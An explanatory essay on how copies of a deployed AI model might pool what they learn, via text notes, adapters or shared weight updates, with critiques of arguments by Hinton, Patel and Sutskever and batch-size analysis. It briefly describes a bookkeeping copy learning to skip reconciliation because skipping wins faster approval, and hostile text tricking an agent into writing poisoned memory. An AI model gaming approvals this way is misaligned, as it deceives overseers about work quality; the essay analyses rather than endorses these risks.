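# Pooling learned experience across many copies of a deployed AI model

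## What it means for copies of a model to pool what they learn

A company offering an AI model to the public runs many copies of it at once. Each copy works on a different task for a different user, so it meets situations the others don't. Pooling means combining what separate copies learned so that other copies can use it. People share what they learn at work through manuals, training courses and conversation, but they cannot transfer the experience itself. Copies of a model might be able to, because they all run on the same stored numbers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines AI systems that spread through the economy, learn on the job as people do, and then "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". How much of that is possible depends on practical matters, such as where a copy can record a lesson and whether the lesson holds outside the workplace where the copy learned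 it.

### Weights, copies and sessions

The stored numbers are the model's weights. A model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a network of simple units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, explains that the weights start out random and training adjusts them. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates the gradient, the direction in which each weight should change to reduce error on those examples, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. After a very large number of steps, the developer stops training, tests the model and puts it into service with its weights fixed. Ordinary use after that, such as a user telling a chatbot that it did a good job, doesn't change them.

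A copy, or instance, is one running process of the model. A fleet is all the running copies of one deployed model. These copies have identical weights but different contexts. A copy's context is the text it can read while it works, including its instructions, the files it has opened, and the conversation so far. A session is one continuous piece of work by one copy.

A copy can improve a good deal within a session as its context fills with useful material. Patel describes writing essays with a model paragraph by paragraph. The early suggestions were bad, so he rewrote them and showed the model his versions, and its suggestions became good. The improvement disappeared when the session ended because it existed only in that session's text, and the next session began with the same weights and none of the text. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a documentation page for developers, describes the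 same default for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each session starts with a fresh context, and any state the agent built up disappears when the session ends.

Suppose a software company runs an AI bookkeeper at three firms, A, B and C. In March, the copy at firm A spends an hour discovering that the export file from the government's tax portal drops a column, and it rebuilds the column from the invoices. In April, a new session at firm A opens the same kind of file and spends another hour discovering the same problem, as do the copies at B and C.

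In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how this forgetting affects performance. They gave an agent the same 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank four times. The agent could search about 700 policy documents, but in the basic version it kept nothing between attempts, and its success rate stayed flat. Mistral Large failed 84 of the 97 tasks every time. When the agent could save a lesson after each attempt, knowing only whether it had succeeded, its success rate over single attempts was 1.6 times the baseline. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times the baseline. Since the test repeats the same tasks, these gains come largely from not having to solve a problem twice. The bookkeeper needs this in April, but it is weaker evidence that a lesson from one problem helps with a different one.

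### Three places to keep a lesson

A lesson has to be stored somewhere to outlast the session it came from, and where it is stored largely determines which copies it can reach. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes text that people can see and edit from memory held in a model's parameters. It further divides memory in parameters into memory held in the model's original weights and memory held in extra parameters attached to the model.

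Saved text is the simplest way to pool what copies learn. Before a session ends, a copy writes a note to a file, such as "the portal's export drops the tax-code column; rebuild it from the invoices", and a later copy reads the note into its context. The model's weights don't change. The note reaches only copies that have permission to open the file and do so at the right moment, so it is useless if no search finds it. Text can even pass between different models. When Tablan and colleagues let Mistral Large read notes accumulated by Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral's success rate rose 22 percentage points above its baseline without notes. Sonnet gained about 7 points from Mistral's notes. Text works badly for skills that nobody manages to put into words. An essay by Pathways AI cites a long literature on this kind of tacit knowledge, in which even careful, structured interviews with experts fail to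 get most of it onto paper.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer adds to a frozen model to change its behaviour for one user, customer or task. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one weight matrix W in the model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The developer leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, U (4,096 by 16) and V (16 by 4,096), so the model computes with W + UV. Training changes only U and V, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the size of W. The company can load firm A's adapter whenever a copy works for firm A and leave it out everywhere else, so the lesson reaches exactly the copies that run with that adapter. The adapter generally does not carry over to another model, because training fitted U and V to one particular W.

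Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Remember*, tested how well an adapter can stand in for notes about a person. They trained a separate adapter for each of eight users in a benchmark of long conversation histories. They used distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another, or of itself when it had more information. The teacher was the base model with the user's recent history in its context. The student was the same model with the adapter and no history, and it learned to match the teacher's answers to the same questions. The adapters answered 59.9% of questions correctly, against 47.8% for a system that looked up saved text. Plain training on the same material reached only 36.9%, so the training method matters a great deal. The adapters gradually lost older facts as they learned new ones, and they tended to make up answers when asked about something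 the user had never mentioned. Fang and colleagues then used the saved text to check the adapters' answers and redo those it did not support, which added 6.2 points. For facts about a particular user, an adapter therefore seems to work better alongside notes than as a replacement for them.

The remaining place to store a lesson is the shared weights. The company gathers material from many sessions, trains the model further on it and replaces the old version with the new one. Every copy at every firm then has the lesson without looking anything up. This method reaches the most copies, but it is also the hardest to undo. New training can overwrite old knowledge, sometimes suddenly and on a large scale, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a given fact is hard to locate in the weights, that methods for deleting one are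 immature, and that each new fact requires a round of training. It says most deployed agents keep their memory in stores that people can inspect for these reasons. Another survey, *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), finds that memory in weights or adapters is generally harder to inspect, edit or trace to its origin than text. However, the company can discard an adapter and leave the base model as it was.

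### What counts as pooling

Three familiar practices look like pooling and are something else. One is copying a finished skill. If an accountant writes a good procedure for year-end closing and the company installs it in every copy of the bookkeeper, one source has supplied many recipients, and nobody has combined anything. The same goes for the model's original abilities, which every copy has from the start. Pooling begins when what the copy at firm A found out and what the copy at firm B found out both end up in something that the copy at firm C can use. (Shared skill libraries, to which many copies contribute, can therefore be a form of pooling.)

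Copies can also send each other messages while they work on a task. Pathways AI describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. But a message stays in the receiving copy's context and is lost when the session ends, unless something saves it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) lists "multiagent orchestration", which coordinates agents on a task, as a separate feature from "dreaming", which reviews past sessions to improve later ones.

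A company may log everything its model did, but the logs won't change how any copy works until some process draws lessons from them and puts those lessons where copies can use them. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the office chat program Slack, memory is separate from transcripts, and some customers can set old transcripts to expire while the memory stays. But a copy can also look back through earlier transcripts from its channel when someone asks it to, and the transcripts then serve as a clumsy form of memory.

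### Four lessons from one bookkeeper

The bookkeeper at the three firms learns about more than the fault in the export file. Four of its lessons show why "merge everything" is a poor rule.

The export lesson is true for anyone who files through the portal and reveals nothing about firm A, so it should go to the whole fleet. But even a lesson that applies to everyone doesn't automatically belong in the shared weights, because it may stop being true. If the tax authority repairs the portal in June, someone can delete a dated note within minutes, but a model that had learned the lesson in its weights might keep rebuilding a column that was no longer missing.

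Suppose copies of a model learn that firm A adds the cost of incoming freight to the value of its stock, while firm B records it as an expense straight away. Using either firm's rule at the other would be wrong, and a blend of the two would be wrong at both. Each rule therefore belongs in its own firm's notes or adapter. The fleet can usefully share the more general lesson that a copy should find out how a firm treats freight before posting the first invoice.

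The copies working for one client, firm C, learn that it buys from a supplier at a secret discount. They need this lesson, because without it they would flag every invoice from that supplier as an error. But firm B may buy from the same supplier and would like to know about the discount, so the lesson has to stay inside firm C, however accurate and useful it is. Access permissions can keep it there if it is saved in a text store, but not if it is trained into shared weights, because the same weights produce the answers for every customer.

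The shortcut lesson should not be shared at all. The copy at firm B correctly notices that the manager approves the accounts sooner when it skips the reconciliation, the step in which a bookkeeper compares the ledger with the bank statement, but it wrongly concludes that the step is worth skipping. A system that learns from approvals will still record this as a success, and if copies at all three firms find the same shortcut, pooling will make the lesson look well confirmed. The experiment by Tablan and colleagues cannot reveal this problem because its benchmark, unlike a busy manager, checked every outcome with perfect reliability. Catching the shortcut requires evidence from outside the approval, such as an auditor's finding months later, and a record of which session the lesson came from.

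Accuracy does little to determine who should receive a lesson. The export, freight and discount lessons are all accurate, but each has a different proper audience. A copy that works only at firm A also has little basis for telling them apart, because the fault in the portal and the treatment of freight both look like standard practice there.

### What products of late 2026 keep and share

The big consumer products pool lessons only within one user's account. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, upgraded in June 2026, that reads a ChatGPT user's conversations and keeps an up-to-date memory of the user's projects and preferences. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user's chats and the work agent Claude Cowork have shared a single memory since August, made up of short files that the user can edit. Strictly speaking, this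 is pooling, because each conversation is a separate session and later ones benefit from earlier ones.

Some products share context or memory across a team. In September, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Space, a workspace in which people and AI agents edit the same documents with shared team context, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*. The Chinese company Tencent had released a beta of its Team Memory in August. Kerner (2026) pointed out in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* that a wrong fact in a shared memory harms the whole team, and that the product had no settled way to handle such errors.

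Claude Tag comes closest to separating local lessons from general ones. Anthropic says it keeps notes for each Slack channel and for the whole workspace. Copies in every channel read the workspace notes, but a copy in a private channel writes only to that channel's notes. If firm A used Claude Tag, the freight rule could be kept in the workspace notes and a confidential matter in a private channel's notes. But other firms' copies would not learn about the fault in the tax portal because, according to Anthropic, workspaces share no memory.

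A developer who builds the bookkeeper on Anthropic's Managed Agents service can share lessons across firms. Each session can open up to eight text stores, each either read-only or writable, so the developer could attach one read-only store of general lessons to every session and give each firm its own writable store. One store can hold 2,000 documents of about 25,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). That makes 50 million tokens, far more than a copy can read at once, so each copy has to select what it needs. Anthropic warns that if hostile text tricks an agent into writing to a store, later sessions will read the result as trusted memory. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process, still a research preview, that partly automates merging. It takes an existing store and up to 100 past transcripts, removes duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted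 entries, and writes a new store, which the developer can inspect and reject. It normally resolves a contradiction by keeping the latest value. That would work for a portal that has been repaired, but if the transcripts came from both firm A and firm B, it could discard a freight rule that is still correct for one of them.

There is little evidence of how well this works in business. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese company Rakuten says memory cut its first-pass errors by 97%, but the announcement does not describe the tasks or how the errors were counted. All of these products store what they learn as text. Updating the shared weights from live use is rarer, although Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does it.

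## The argument that pooling gives AI an advantage no human workforce has

Long before any company tried it in a product, people argued that digital minds could share what they learn. Early versions of the argument concerned minds that did not yet exist and were vague about how the sharing would work. Later versions are more concrete because they rely on a mechanism developers use to train large models, but a model in training learns under much better conditions than a deployed copy.

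### From copied minds to merged experience

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys what a mind running on a computer could do that a person could not. One advantage is that it can be copied. A child needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, and raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. Another copy of a digital mind costs only the hardware to run it. Copying spreads only what the original already knew. To share later learning, Sotala suggests that a mind that has mastered a skill could put it into a self-contained module and give it to all the others. This works only "to the extent that skills can be modularized", and Sotala adds that the advantage shrinks if minds turn out to be hard to understand and modify. The closest thing to such a module today is an adapter, which generally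 works only on the model it was trained for.

Sotala and Valpola (2012) noted that earlier writers had assumed copied minds would have no special way to share new information. *Coalescing Minds* proposed connecting human brains through an artificial extension of the cortex, or connecting software emulations of brains. Separate streams of thought would each change the connections between neurons, and the system would combine those changes into one memory that all the streams could use.

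Their best example is an economist who merges with a physicist. Some pattern in economics may resemble one in physics, but only someone who knows both subjects deeply would notice. The two could explain their fields to each other, but they would first have to know that the explanation was worth the time. The AI bookkeeper has the same problem with notes, because a copy at firm C won't search for a warning about a fault it doesn't suspect. Sotala and Valpola call their proposal speculative and admit that they skip most of the engineering, but the obstacles they list are still relevant. One mind might hold secrets that others had entrusted to it, like firm C's discount, and an enemy might deliberately build a flawed mind for a group to absorb.

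In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, explains the advantage by a difference in hardware. Digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but exactly the same model can run on many of them. A computer that exploited the quirks of its own analog circuits could use far less power, but whatever it learned would work only on that device and would be lost when the device died. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and biological brains work this way. A younger device can learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, a form of distillation that Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

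Identical digital copies can share what they learn more quickly than people can. Each copy trains on different data and computes a change to its weights, and then all the copies apply the average of those changes. If the shared weights are W and copy i computes the change Δᵢ, the new weights for all n copies are W + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/n. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

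This is a fair account of training. Developers split the training text among many processors and combine the gradients at every step. But during training, the developer has chosen the text, the model's predictions can be checked against each next word, and combining the gradients so often keeps the copies identical. A copy that spends a month at firm A has none of these advantages, so the success of large-scale training doesn't establish that copies can merge what they learn on the job.

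Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, applies the idea to a company with a central AI, "mega-Sundar", named after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai sees the company through filtered reports, whereas mega-Sundar would send out specialised copies of itself to handle customers, code and negotiations, then reabsorb what each had learned. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers, but he expects better methods than averaging, such as written summaries, shared internal representations and direct edits to the weights. His strongest claim is that every bit of tacit knowledge from millions of copies would be "perfectly preserved", but he gives no method that would achieve this. He also assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and is only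 "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Patel interviewed the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever thinks of superintelligence more as a superb learner than as a finished expert, like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel introduced the idea of merging. He asked whether copies learning every job in the economy at once, "and then amalgamating their learnings", would amount to a superintelligence even if nobody improved the software. Patel has called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Sutskever replied that very rapid economic growth was possible, but did not say whether copies could merge.

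Later in the conversation, Sutskever was more doubtful. He expects companies to specialise, because each will have used a great deal of computing power and experience to get good at one thing. Patel objected that a company with such a learner could put a copy in every job. Sutskever called that "a valid argument", but had a strong intuition that this would not happen. So it would be wrong to cite him as a supporter of the merging argument. He also estimated that AI that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

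### Five premises

Between them, these writers need five things to be true:

1. Each copy learns something useful at work.
2. The developer can extract the lesson from the session in which the copy learned it.
3. Combining lessons costs much less than having every copy learn them again.
4. The combined lessons help copies that work elsewhere.
5. The result exceeds what any one worker could know.

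A lesson must pass the first four tests to be useful to the fleet. If 80% of lessons passed each test, independently of the others, only about 41% would pass all four.

**Learning at work.** The banking agent that Tablan and colleagues tested did much better once it could save lessons, so copies clearly can learn something. But they may learn less than people do from the same amount of experience. Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, reports that babies learn language much faster and more efficiently than language models do. Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and gave the example of a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice.

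Pooling can make up for slow learning by individual copies. If a copy learned only a hundredth as much in a day as a person would, a thousand copies would together learn ten times as much as the person, as long as they learned different things. People also disagree about how long the problem will last. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, so he is describing what they hope to achieve and has a stake in it.

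The most useful evidence on how much of a session reaches the weights comes from Fang and colleagues' adapters. Distillation got far more out of the same conversations than plain training did, so the amount depends on the method. The adapters were learning facts about a user, which a transcript states outright. Lessons about how to do a job well are harder to extract. If the bookkeeper takes 3,000 steps to close a year's accounts and the manager approves the result, the record doesn't show which of those steps mattered.

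Suppose a copy needs an hour to work out the fault in the tax portal's export file by itself. Writing a note about the fault takes a minute, and reading the note takes two seconds. If 1,000 sessions read the note and 20 of them open the file, the fleet spends about 34 minutes and saves 20 hours. If the note is instead about how firm B treats freight, and the 1,000 sessions are at other firms, the fleet spends the same 34 minutes and saves no time, and some copies may apply the rule where it is wrong. Pooling each lesson takes little time, but someone has to choose which lessons to pool. Putting a lesson in the weights removes the reading time but adds the work of training and retesting the model.

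There is some evidence that lessons from different networks can fit together. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) describes work by Cheng and colleagues, published that November, which found that different language models learn very similar internal representations. A simple rotation and scaling can largely convert one network's representations into another's. If that holds between separately trained models, conversion should be even easier between copies that began with identical weights. However, a common representation wouldn't resolve contradictions between lessons, such as the one between firm A's freight rule and firm B's.

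The premise that lessons from one task help with others has the least evidence behind it, because Tablan and colleagues tested their agent's notes only on the tasks the notes came from. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, only more so. If he is right, even if a fleet collects a huge number of lessons, most of them might help only with cases very like the ones they came from.

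**A fleet of AI copies that pool their experience can learn more than one worker could know.** Its advantage is clearest with rare events. Suppose a kind of fraud turns up in one case out of 100,000. An accountant who handles one case a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years handles 10,000 cases and has about a 10% chance of ever meeting it. A fleet that handles a million cases a day meets it about ten times a day. The advantage is much smaller with common problems, because each copy would soon have met them anyway, and the thousandth report of the same fault adds nothing new.

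A summary of one of Hinton's lectures, *hinton living with alien beings*, illustrates the same idea with a thousand students at a university that offers a thousand courses. Each student takes one course, but if they could share weights as they went, every one of them would know the content of all thousand after a few years. The example makes the argument's other premises look easier to meet than they are, because a university has already checked its courses, and they mostly don't contradict each other. One set of weights may also be limited in how much it can hold. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital summarises it, is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations always need updating. They use it to argue for continual learning, but a merged model is also much smaller than the world, and may have to lose some detail about firm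 A to make room for firm B.

### A trillion bits against a hundred

Hinton often quantifies the advantage of digital copies. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections would exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their changes. The lecture summary *hinton living with alien beings* says that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, so one such exchange moves as many bits as about ten billion sentences.

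Other versions give quite different ratios. In a second summary, *geoffrey hinton ai and our future*, the copies share a billion bits, which makes the ratio ten million. According to the abstract of a 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, digital copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". The ratio depends almost entirely on how many weights one assumes. If a developer doubled the number of weights, the ratio would double, even if no copy had learned anything more. It also depends on how precisely the copies record each change. At 16 bits per weight, a common choice, a trillion weights need 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes, and the ratio rises to 160 billion.

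All of these figures measure a channel's capacity, the most it could carry. They don't measure how much of what it carries is new to the copies receiving it. Suppose a session at firm A produced a transcript of 50,000 tokens, including the final grade, and the model has a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) tokens. Each token takes 17 bits to specify, so 850,000 bits are enough for the whole transcript. The training program computes the change to the weights from the transcript and the starting weights, and every other copy already has the starting weights. The copy at firm A could therefore send the transcript instead of the change, and the others could run the same program (with the same random numbers, if it uses any) and get exactly the same new weights.

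In the notation of information theory, if D is the transcript, W the shared starting weights and Δ the change, then

H(Δ | W) ≤ H(D) ≤ 850,000 bits,

where H is the average amount of information in something and the bar means "for someone who already knows". The change may touch a trillion weights, but it carries less than a millionth of a trillion bits about the session. Even 850,000 is generous. The copy wrote much of the transcript itself, and the other copies, having the same weights, could have predicted a good deal of it.

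When the lesson comes only from a grade, the amount is tiny. Sutskever explained to Patel how reinforcement learning works in its simplest form. The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of actions and then produces a solution. Something grades the solution, and the training program uses that one score as the signal for every action along the way. Until the grade arrives, the model learns nothing. A grade that can only be success or failure supplies at most one bit, and it supplies less than that when the result is predictable. If the success rate is p, the average information in a grade is

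H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The table applies this to a fleet of 10,000 copies that each finish one session.

| Success rate | Bits per grade | Bits from 10,000 grades | Equivalent in 100-bit sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 4,690 | 47 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 808 | 8 |

If the copies usually succeed, the grades from the whole fleet hold about as much information as a page or two of text. Averaging spreads that information over a trillion weights without adding to it. Sutskever expects some help from value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

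The one-bit limit applies only to the grade. A session usually contains much more that a copy could learn from, such as error messages, documents and corrections from users. The bookkeeper found the missing column by comparing the file with the invoices, and the manager's later approval added very little. Similarly, Tablan and colleagues' agent could write useful lessons when it was told only whether it had succeeded, because it still had the record of what it had tried.

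Counting bits also understates how useful a sentence can be. "The export drops the tax-code column; rebuild it from the invoices" takes very few bits and saves an hour, because the reader already knows what columns and invoices are. Weights can hold skills that nobody knows how to put into words, and that is a better reason to care about them than bit counts.

### What people already pool

Workers at an airline together know more than any one of them does, so comparing a fleet of AI copies with a single worker overstates the fleet's advantage. People have long pooled experience through writing, apprenticeship, firms and markets. Patel's essay quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues in *The WEIRDest People in the World* that cumulative culture "turns societies into collective brains". Henrich holds that a society's inventiveness depends heavily on how freely information moves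 among its members and from one generation to the next. Patel's own examples of technology that became safer through use are aeroplanes and the Linux operating system. In both cases, many people noticed failures and fixed them for everyone else without needing to merge their brains.

Sotala discusses a strong form of this objection from James Bach, who argued in 2010 that corporations, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. On this view, AI would make such organisations more powerful but not different in kind. Sotala replies that organisations become less efficient as they grow, that small interest groups can divert them from their goals, and that they can't use the co-operative advantages open to digital minds. The third reason assumes what is in dispute. Establishing whether skill transfer between copies differs from what a good firm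 does requires looking at what firms find difficult.

The advantage should be easiest to see in tacit skill, because experts can't write most of it down. Patel points out that people spend years, often decades, learning what they need for their jobs, and that concentrating talented people in the same cities and firms has huge benefits even though it improves the flow of knowledge only slightly. Training can teach a model tacit skill without anyone explaining what makes work good, because it adjusts the model's weights using examples of good work.

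The claim about fidelity needs qualifying. A company can copy a file of weights without error, but training experience into the weights loses information, as Fang and colleagues' adapters showed. If training garbles a lesson, every copy receives the same garbled version. Although Patel's essay is enthusiastic about lossless transfer, one of its footnotes suggests that future AIs may want to keep communicating in discrete tokens, because having to compress information is what turns it into insight.

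Speed makes a bigger difference, mostly because each additional employee has to spend time learning. If a skill takes a 40-hour course, teaching it to 10,000 employees takes 400,000 hours of their time, and every new hire needs the course too. A developer who puts the same skill into the shared weights trains and tests it once, after which teaching the ten-thousandth copy takes no more work than teaching the second. Saved text falls between the two, since it is quick to distribute but each copy still has to find and read it. Most products of late 2026 pool lessons as saved text, so they are more like a company with an excellent manual and very fast readers than like Hinton's averaging copies.

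A human workforce also has an advantage, which is variety. When Patel asked Sutskever what would be gained by making many copies of him, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because "you want people who think differently rather than the same". He blames the sameness of current models on their having learned from the same data. Ten thousand accountants make different mistakes, and some of them will catch the others' errors. Copies of one bookkeeper are more likely to make the same mistake at every firm, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. A population of copies therefore shouldn't count for as much as an equal number of people in Henrich's collective brain.

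The advantage that no human workforce can match is therefore fairly narrow. Once training has put a skill into the shared weights, giving it to another worker takes almost no effort, even if nobody can describe the skill. This matters little for the fault in the tax portal, because a trade newsletter could warn human bookkeepers about it within a week. It matters much more for a skill like spotting doctored invoices. An auditor may take twenty years to develop that skill and can explain only part of it to a junior colleague, so the rest is lost when the auditor retires. A model could learn it from cases at thousands of firms, provided someone eventually found out which invoices were doctored, and an update could then give it to every copy on the same day.

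## Training one model on every copy's sessions

The most direct way to put a skill into the shared weights is to train on all the copies' sessions together. The company works out from each copy's sessions how the model should have behaved, computes gradients, updates the weights and sends them to the whole fleet. It then repeats the process with new sessions from the updated copies.

Companies usually log the text of a session and train on it later on other machines, so they process each session twice, once to serve the user and once to train the model. Derehag (2026), in *Online Learning for LLMs*, avoided the second pass by keeping the intermediate results in memory on the machine that served the user. In a small test that updated an adapter after each answer, this cut the time from request to updated adapter by about a third. It also raised peak memory on the serving machine from 3 to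 16 gigabytes, and companies with busy services would rather use that memory to serve other users.

### What averaging across copies does

A batch is the set of examples behind one update. Suppose n copies with the same weights W each finish b sessions, and L(s, W) measures the model's error on session s. The average gradient from copy i is gᵢ = (1/b) Σⱼ ∇L(sᵢⱼ, W), where ∇L is the gradient of the error. Averaging over the copies gives

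(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ = (1/nb) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇L(sᵢⱼ, W).

If n copies each compute a gradient on b sessions, the average of their gradients is exactly what one learner would compute on a batch of nb sessions. A thousand copies that average their gradients therefore take a single step together, with a more accurate estimate of its direction than one copy would have alone.

The direction needs careful measuring because much of what happens in a single session is accidental. A manager in a bad mood may reject good work, and one in a hurry may approve bad work. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives the standard account of how batch size affects this noise. If Σ is the covariance of the gradients from single examples, the covariance of the average over B examples is Σ/B. With n copies contributing equally, the variance of the noise falls as 1/n.

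Suppose the right change to some weight is +1, and the changes estimated from individual sessions scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 10. An estimate from one session has the right sign only about 54% of the time. The average over 100 sessions, with a standard deviation of 1, has the right sign about 84% of the time. With 10,000 sessions, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the sign is practically certain to be right.

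McCandlish and colleagues point out that the 1/B rule holds strictly only when the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Sessions at one firm are not independent, because they share a manager, a filing system and perhaps a faulty file. If the gradients from any two sessions have correlation ρ, and each has variance σ², the variance of the average over n sessions is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ². Even with a correlation of 0.01, averaging ten thousand sessions reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 99 independent ones.

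### The critical batch

A more accurate gradient lets the developer take a longer step without overshooting. McCandlish and colleagues approximate the expected loss after a step of size ε as

L − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B),

where G is the true gradient and H describes how the loss curves. The term ε|G|² is the gain from moving in the right direction. The last term is the cost of overshooting, and noise adds to it. A larger batch shrinks the noise, but it does nothing about GᵀHG, because even a perfect gradient gives the slope only at the current weights. Beyond a certain point, the developer knows the direction well enough and simply has to take another step.

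If the developer uses the best step size for each batch size, then over a whole training run

S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B).

Here S is the number of updates needed to reach a given level of performance, S_min is the number needed with unlimited data in every batch, and B_crit is the critical batch size. Since each update uses B sessions, the total number of sessions is E = E_min (1 + B/B_crit), where E_min is the smallest number of sessions that can reach that level.

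| Batch, relative to the critical batch | Updates, relative to the minimum | Sessions, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Increasing the batch size from one to ten times the critical batch size cuts the number of updates from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum but uses 5.5 times as many sessions. Another tenfold increase reduces the number of updates by about another 8%.

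This matters more for a deployed fleet than for ordinary training, because each update may have to wait for new sessions. Suppose a skill needs at least 100 updates, and each takes five hours. A fleet that fills one critical batch in five hours needs 200 updates, or about 42 days. A fleet ten times larger needs about 23 days, and one a hundred times larger needs about 21.

In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes from about 20, for a network that compressed small images, to more than 10 million, for one that played the video game Dota 2. They could predict the size to within roughly a factor of ten from the simplified noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², which compares the noise in single-example gradients with the size of the true gradient.

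Researchers have since revised how they find the critical batch. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that it grows mainly with the amount of training data, and much less with the size of the model. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly by continuing to train partly trained models at several batch sizes and looking for the largest batch that did not harm training. The critical batch began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. Estimates from the noise scale had been too low by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the simplified noise scale only as a guide to intuition.

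Those language-model experiments used ordinary text. Learning from sessions usually means reinforcement learning, and McCandlish and colleagues expected its sparse rewards and long tasks to make gradients noisier. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a detection score of 0.18 with batches of 128, 0.81 with 1,024, and 0.85 with both 2,048 and 4,096. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues at Tencent trained a model on mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. With batches of 64 to 1,024 problems, the model learned about equally well from the same total number of attempts, so larger batches meant fewer updates. This pattern did not hold at 2,048 and 4,096 problems, and it depended on raising the learning rate, which sets the length of each step, along with the batch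 size. When they doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more attempts to reach the same score.

Splitting a batch into several updates does not free a large fleet from the limit on useful batch size, although the option will appeal to a company that has to wait hours for each batch. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight updates per batch and found a lower limit. As the learning rate rose tenfold, the critical batch fell from about 9,000 attempts to about 2,000.

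### More copies on one task, or copies on different tasks

The 1/n rule applies to copies that do similar work. Suppose a company has 1,000 copies of the bookkeeper, all working for bakeries, and each contributes one session. Together, the sessions give an accurate estimate of how the model should change to keep a bakery's books. If the company instead spreads the copies over 100 trades, with ten in each, the noise variance of the estimate for any one trade is 100 times higher, but the model also gets some training in 99 other trades.

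Adding copies that do the same kind of work makes a lesson more reliable, but this benefit runs out around the critical batch size. The model can keep benefiting long past that point if the added copies do new kinds of work, because they widen what it can learn. Hinton's example of copies that each take a different university course relies entirely on this wider coverage, although people often explain it with the averaging formula.

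One average gradient still updates the model for every trade. If a share wₖ of the sessions comes from trade k, whose gradient is Gₖ, the pooled gradient is Σₖ wₖGₖ. A trade that supplies one session in a thousand gets a thousandth of the weight, unless the developer gives its sessions more. When two trades need opposite changes, their gradients partly cancel.

Variety across sessions also makes the gradients noisier, so training on a varied fleet can make use of larger batches. In Dota 2, McCandlish and colleagues found a higher gradient noise scale for the full five-on-five game than for a restricted one-on-one game, and they suspected that the greater diversity of situations was the reason.

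### Cursor's models learn from live use

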